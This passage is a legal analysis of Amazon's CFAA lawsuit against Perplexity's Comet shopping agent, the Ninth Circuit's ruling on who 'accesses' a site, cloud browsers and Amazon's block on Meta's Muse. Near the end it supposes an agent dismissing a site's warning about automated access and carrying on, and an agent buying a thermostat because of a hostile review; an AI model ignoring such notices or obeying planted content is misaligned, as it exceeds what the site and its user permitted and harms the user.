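Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a service that triggered messages on Facebook's website, and it continued after Facebook objected. The court held it liable under the CFAA even though its users had agreed to take part. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes Chesney's order as the first to extend this approach to AI agents.

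In both *Power Ventures* and Perplexity's case, a company worked through its users' accounts after the website had told it to stop. Ropes & Gray point out that the court in *Power Ventures* concentrated on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures had itself accessed Facebook's servers. Perplexity challenged the same assumption in its own case.

Perplexity also asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction later proved wrong. She refused, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, because the figure was based on the value of the whole company and she couldn't tell how much of it depended on access to Amazon accounts. The injunction never took effect. On the day it was due to start, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping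 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

A three-judge panel cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. The judges asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers before asking whether it had permission. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps in their reasoning.

The judges first traced the path of a request. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product, her browser contacts Amazon and displays the page. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The assistant carries them out in her browser. The browser sends any new request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

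Amazon argued that this didn't matter, because Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant inside password-protected accounts. The panel therefore considered whether Perplexity had used the assistant as a tool to gain access. It decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not, "by themselves", count as access by Perplexity.

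The assistant couldn't be the intruder either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person, and they held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. Companies count as persons under that definition, so this part of the reasoning doesn't protect a company whose own computers enter a site. Perplexity succeeded because its servers had no contact with Amazon's.

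The panel could distinguish its earlier decision in *Power Ventures* because the court had never examined access closely in that case. *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) was a closer comparison. There, a California court found no access by the maker of a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Ropes & Gray note that Comet's assistant is more active than that extension, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the website's.

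Ambiguity in the CFAA counted in Perplexity's favour because, under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law for the defendant. The same wording governs private lawsuits under the CFAA, so the rule applies to them too. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity access Amazon's servers.

The panel rejected the California claim for the same reason, although that law is broader and also covers a person who causes access. This step is the least convincing, because a server that tells an assistant what to do next seems to be at least one cause of the browser's next request, even if the user set the task. The panel answered that the inquiry still focuses on the person "accessing or causing the access", and it treated the user as that person.

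### What the court left undecided

Because the panel found no access by Perplexity, it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but notes that it didn't overturn *Power Ventures*. That decision still counts against a company that itself accesses a site after being told to stop.

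The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access", to Comet's dealings with Amazon and to the evidence in front of them. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini suggests a claim for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as their servers. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

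A breach-of-contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim has failed. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, on whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibited the copying. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in 2022 when hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

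### Arguments about control and choice

Amazon says publicly that agents should identify themselves and respect a business's decision not to deal with them. It compares them with food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and with travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The comparison fits Comet poorly, because the customer is using a browser on her own computer to buy from a shop where she already has an account. She may think of Comet as her way of visiting the shop, not as another business between her and the shop.

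The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that the panel had disregarded evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant. It also said the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions. In a brief filed before the August ruling, the publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) likewise argued that Perplexity itself accesses the site. It said news organisations need to manage access to their content to survive online.

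EFF, which supports Perplexity, calls the ruling right both legally and technically because users operate the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a joint brief for Perplexity. In the Knight Institute's summary, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, they warn that Amazon's interpretation of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

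The association's description of control is fair. A user who asks for a cheap kettle doesn't choose which pages the assistant opens or which button it presses, and Perplexity's model may do both. But a hacking law is a poor way to hold Perplexity responsible for those choices. If visiting a website with software it had prohibited counted as hacking, ordinary visitors could be prosecuted for their choice of browser. The association's complaint about uncertainty is stronger. After a bad purchase, both parties could deny responsibility, Perplexity because the user was the one shopping and the user because she never chose the product.

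### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The panel's opinion therefore stands, including its view that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

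The lawsuit continued after Amazon lost the injunction. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling was limited to the evidence then before the judges, so new evidence about how the system works could lead to a different result.

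Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint at a hearing on 20 November. Eslinger (2026), a reporter for the legal news service Law360, wrote that the judge thought at least one claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable. If those employees used Amazon's site themselves, Perplexity would find it harder to argue that only its customers had accessed it.

A ruling reported by Eslinger (2026) on 1 December removed part of the lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with claims about the Perplexity assistant used on iPhones and iPads. Amazon still has to prove those claims, which have only survived a request for dismissal. The published summary doesn't give the reasons for the ruling or specify whether the assistant runs on the device or on Perplexity's servers, so the ruling can't yet support any conclusion about cloud browsers.

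### How far the reasoning reaches a cloud browser

No court in the case has ruled on a cloud browser, so the following is analysis, not a statement of the law. It assumes the website has objected to the agent. The last column applies the August reasoning to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the website | Likely result on access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's everyday browser | The user's | The user accesses the site, as with Comet |
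| Separate browser on the user's computer | The user's | Probably the same, since only the cookies differ |
| Cloud browser during a takeover | The provider's | Uncertain, but the user is choosing each click |
| Cloud browser working on its own | The provider's | Uncertain, and the provider has lost its best argument |

If the electricity company bans agents and the customer's cloud browser fetches her invoice anyway, the request comes from OpenAI's computer. The panel's finding that Perplexity "does not directly communicate" with Amazon's servers therefore wouldn't help OpenAI.

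OpenAI could still argue that the customer is accessing her own account with a tool that runs elsewhere. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, draws a comparison to the *Cablevision* case that would support this argument. The court in that case held that customers of a television recording service made the copies themselves because they pressed the button. A customer who tells an agent to fetch last month's invoice has also, in a sense, pressed a button. But *Cablevision* was about copyright, and an agent navigating a website has to make many more decisions than a recorder does.

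Goldman's other comparison is less helpful to a cloud provider. Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy tickets before other people could. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG passed their purchase requests through network addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A cloud browser also reaches the site from the provider's addresses, although a provider that signs its requests isn't trying to hide.

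If a court decided that the provider had accessed the site, it would have to decide whether the provider had permission, a question the August panel avoided. *Power Ventures* would favour a website that had told the provider to stop. A website that had set its filters to admit ChatGPT's signed requests would struggle to argue that they were unauthorised. The question would be harder for websites that had never expressed a view, or that had admitted an agent before it could sign in.

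The age of the instruction might also matter. The panel observed that Comet's assistant couldn't operate "wholly independently" and relied on the user's direction (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). The monthly invoice job also follows the customer's direction, but she may have given it a year ago. Ropes & Gray lists greater autonomy among the factors that could change the result. Whether the customer was watching seems less important, because the August decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon.

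This gives companies a legal reason to keep agents on the user's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. The easiest way to follow that advice is to put the agent in the user's everyday browser, which exposes all her accounts. Companies could also follow it by running the agent in a separate browser on her computer, which would put fewer logins at risk.

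### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon soon faced an agent with a different design, Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September 2026. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser. It asks users to confirm purchases and other sensitive actions, and it uses a service's website when the service has no programming interface for other software.

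Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from its AI agent, Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can't see their passwords.

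A hacking claim against Meta might be stronger than the one against Perplexity, since Muse's browser doesn't run on the customer's device. But in the message it showed to Muse users, Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use. Amazon declined to comment on legal action, so the wording may be little indication of what it would argue in court. It may have chosen those conditions because they apply wherever the browser runs.

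Amazon's comparison with delivery apps also fits Muse better than Comet, because Meta runs the browser that visits the shop. Amazon partly follows a similar rule itself. Its Buy for Me service, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But each brand has to discover the service and object, whereas Amazon wants other companies' agents to stay away unless it agrees.

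### The user's own exposure

The August ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the person who accesses the site. Goldman asks what this means for users, and whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against them instead.

A claim of that kind would probably be weak if she only used her own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The electricity customer is allowed to open her invoices, and asking an agent to do it doesn't give her access to anyone else's files. The Ninth Circuit's concern about making users criminals also helps her, but the court didn't rule on a claim against a user. A customer who got past a technical block would be in a worse position.

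Breach of contract is the more realistic risk. Customers accept a website's terms when they open an account, often without reading them, and those terms may forbid automated access. Amazon told Muse users that continued use of an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A company seems more likely to block a household's agent or suspend its account than to sue, because one customer's downloads will rarely cause a loss worth suing over. A suspension could still cut off the customer's access to bills and order history.

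Goldman sees a difficult policy choice. If websites can enforce every ban on agents through their terms, people will have to check each service's rules or risk breaking them by accident. If websites can't, they lose a way to keep out software that they have clearly refused and that may do real harm. Websites could remove part of the difficulty by telling customers about a ban when an agent arrives, as Amazon did, because customers may not have noticed the rule.

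Even a clear notice may not reach someone who has left an agent to work alone. If the electricity company displays a pop-up during the monthly invoice job, the agent may close it like any other banner and carry on. The company could then say it had warned the customer, though she never saw the warning. The August ruling doesn't settle whether a notice shown only to her agent counts as notice to her. She would do well to read the site's terms before setting up the job, and to tell the agent to stop if it sees a message about automated access and report it to her.

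The panel decided only who had accessed the site, not who pays for an agent's mistakes. Perplexity argued that any intention to enter protected areas, such as Amazon's checkout page, belonged to the user because the assistant acted at her direction. If a court extended that argument to placing an order, she might have to pay for a thermostat that her agent bought because of a hostile review. The ruling doesn't settle that question, so the agent's provider may still share the cost.
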